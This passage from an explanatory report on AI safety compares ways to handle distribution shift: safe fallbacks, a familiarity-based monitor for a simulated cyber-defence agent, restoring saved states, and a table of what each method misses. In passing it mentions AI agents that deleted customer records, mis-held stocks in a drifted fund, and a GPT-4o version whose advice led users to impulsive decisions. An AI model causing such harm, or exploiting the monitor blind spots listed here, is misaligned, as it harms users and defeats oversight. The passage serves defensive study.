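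Liaw and Plaut proved in 2026 that an agent can also learn when to fall back on a safe action without a mentor. In situations fairly close to its training, the agent follows its policy unless it has enough evidence that the policy does badly there. In very unfamiliar situations, it always takes the safe action. An agent that will run for longer may explore a wider range of situations. The proof assumes that rewards change smoothly as situations become less familiar, and that situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution. A system that shifts its own inputs breaks the second assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The fallback must also be safe in the current situation, and stopping a car on a motorway, for example, is not safe.

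### Returning to an earlier state

An operator may still be able to undo a shift that has already begun. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos, 2024) tested this with a program that defends a simulated network of 13 machines. An attacker starts on one user's machine and tries to disrupt a critical server. At each step, the defender can inspect a machine, plant a decoy, remove malicious files, or restore a machine to a known safe state.

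The defender had separate policies for two kinds of attacker. One takes over each part of the network before moving on to the next, and the other knows the layout and goes straight for the server. Samaddar and colleagues recorded 10,000 episodes of 100 steps against each and built a monitor that raises an alarm when a combination of state, action and next state never occurred in the records. In 1,000 new episodes against each of the same kinds of attacker, the monitor raised false alarms in 15 episodes for the first kind and 1 for the second. Raising the threshold slightly, so that transitions with a probability below one in 100,000 also counted as unfamiliar, made the monitor flag all 1,000 episodes for the first kind and 782 for the second.

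In the main test, the attacker switched from the first strategy to the second partway through an episode. The alarm came one step later. The defender immediately restored the affected machine and switched to the right policy at the next step. Each episode therefore had at most two unfamiliar transitions.

In a second version, the defender switched to the right policy but didn't restore the machine. Because the network started from the wrong state, it kept moving into states that the monitor had never recorded. The language models that took over a drifted investment fund had a similar problem, since most of them had the right goal but still held the wrong stocks.

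When the attacker switched to a strategy for which the defender had no policy, the alarm still came quickly, but each episode had many more unfamiliar transitions. A quick alarm helps little if the defender doesn't know how to respond. Samaddar and colleagues also point out that a real network may behave differently from the simulator.

The attacker caused the shift in this study, so it provides evidence about recovery but not about self-caused shift. When the system itself causes the shift, the operator has to change the model or the training procedure as well as restore the state, because restoring the state leaves the cause in place. In the invented forecast example, retraining moved the forecast to 0.4 from any starting point, so an operator who reset it to 0 and kept retraining would end up at 0.4 again.

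A saved state also has to be older than the shift. Suppose a company keeps daily copies of an agent's memory for 30 days, and the memory has been drifting for 45 days when somebody notices. Every copy then contains the drift. The company has to keep copies for longer than the longest detection delay it expects, and that delay is hard to estimate for slow shifts.

Some things, such as the deleted customer records, can't be restored. OpenAI could bring back the earlier version of GPT-4o within days, but it couldn't undo any impulsive decisions users had made on the newer version's advice.

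Developers can make more harm reversible in advance. If the agent on the file server could only move files to a holding folder that empties after 30 days, the company would have a month to notice the same mistake. This lengthens the lead time without requiring a faster detector.

### The methods compared

A Lyapunov density model, the distance rule for asking for help, and an alarm that triggers a restore all measure how familiar a situation is, which limits the benefit of combining them. All three can miss a harmful state that looks ordinary. The path-specific objective doesn't rely on familiarity, but it depends on a causal diagram that may be wrong.

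| Method | When it acts | What developers need to know | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-specific objective | During training | The causal diagram, which states are delicate, and how those states would develop by default | Side effects, and incentives along the paths that remain |
| Lyapunov density model | Before each action | Recorded transitions that cover enough familiar behaviour | Harm in familiar states |
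| Failure filter on a world model | Before each action | Examples of failures, and an accurate model of what actions lead to | Kinds of failure absent from the examples |
| Asking for help | In an unfamiliar situation, before acting | A safe mentor who answers in time, and a reliable measure of similarity | Harm in situations that only seem similar to ones the mentor has judged |
| Safe fallback | In an unfamiliar or risky situation, before acting | An action that is safe in that situation | Harm the system doesn't recognise as a risk |
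| Restoring an earlier state | After an alarm | A saved state from before the shift, and what caused the shift | Harm that nobody can undo, or that raises no alarm |
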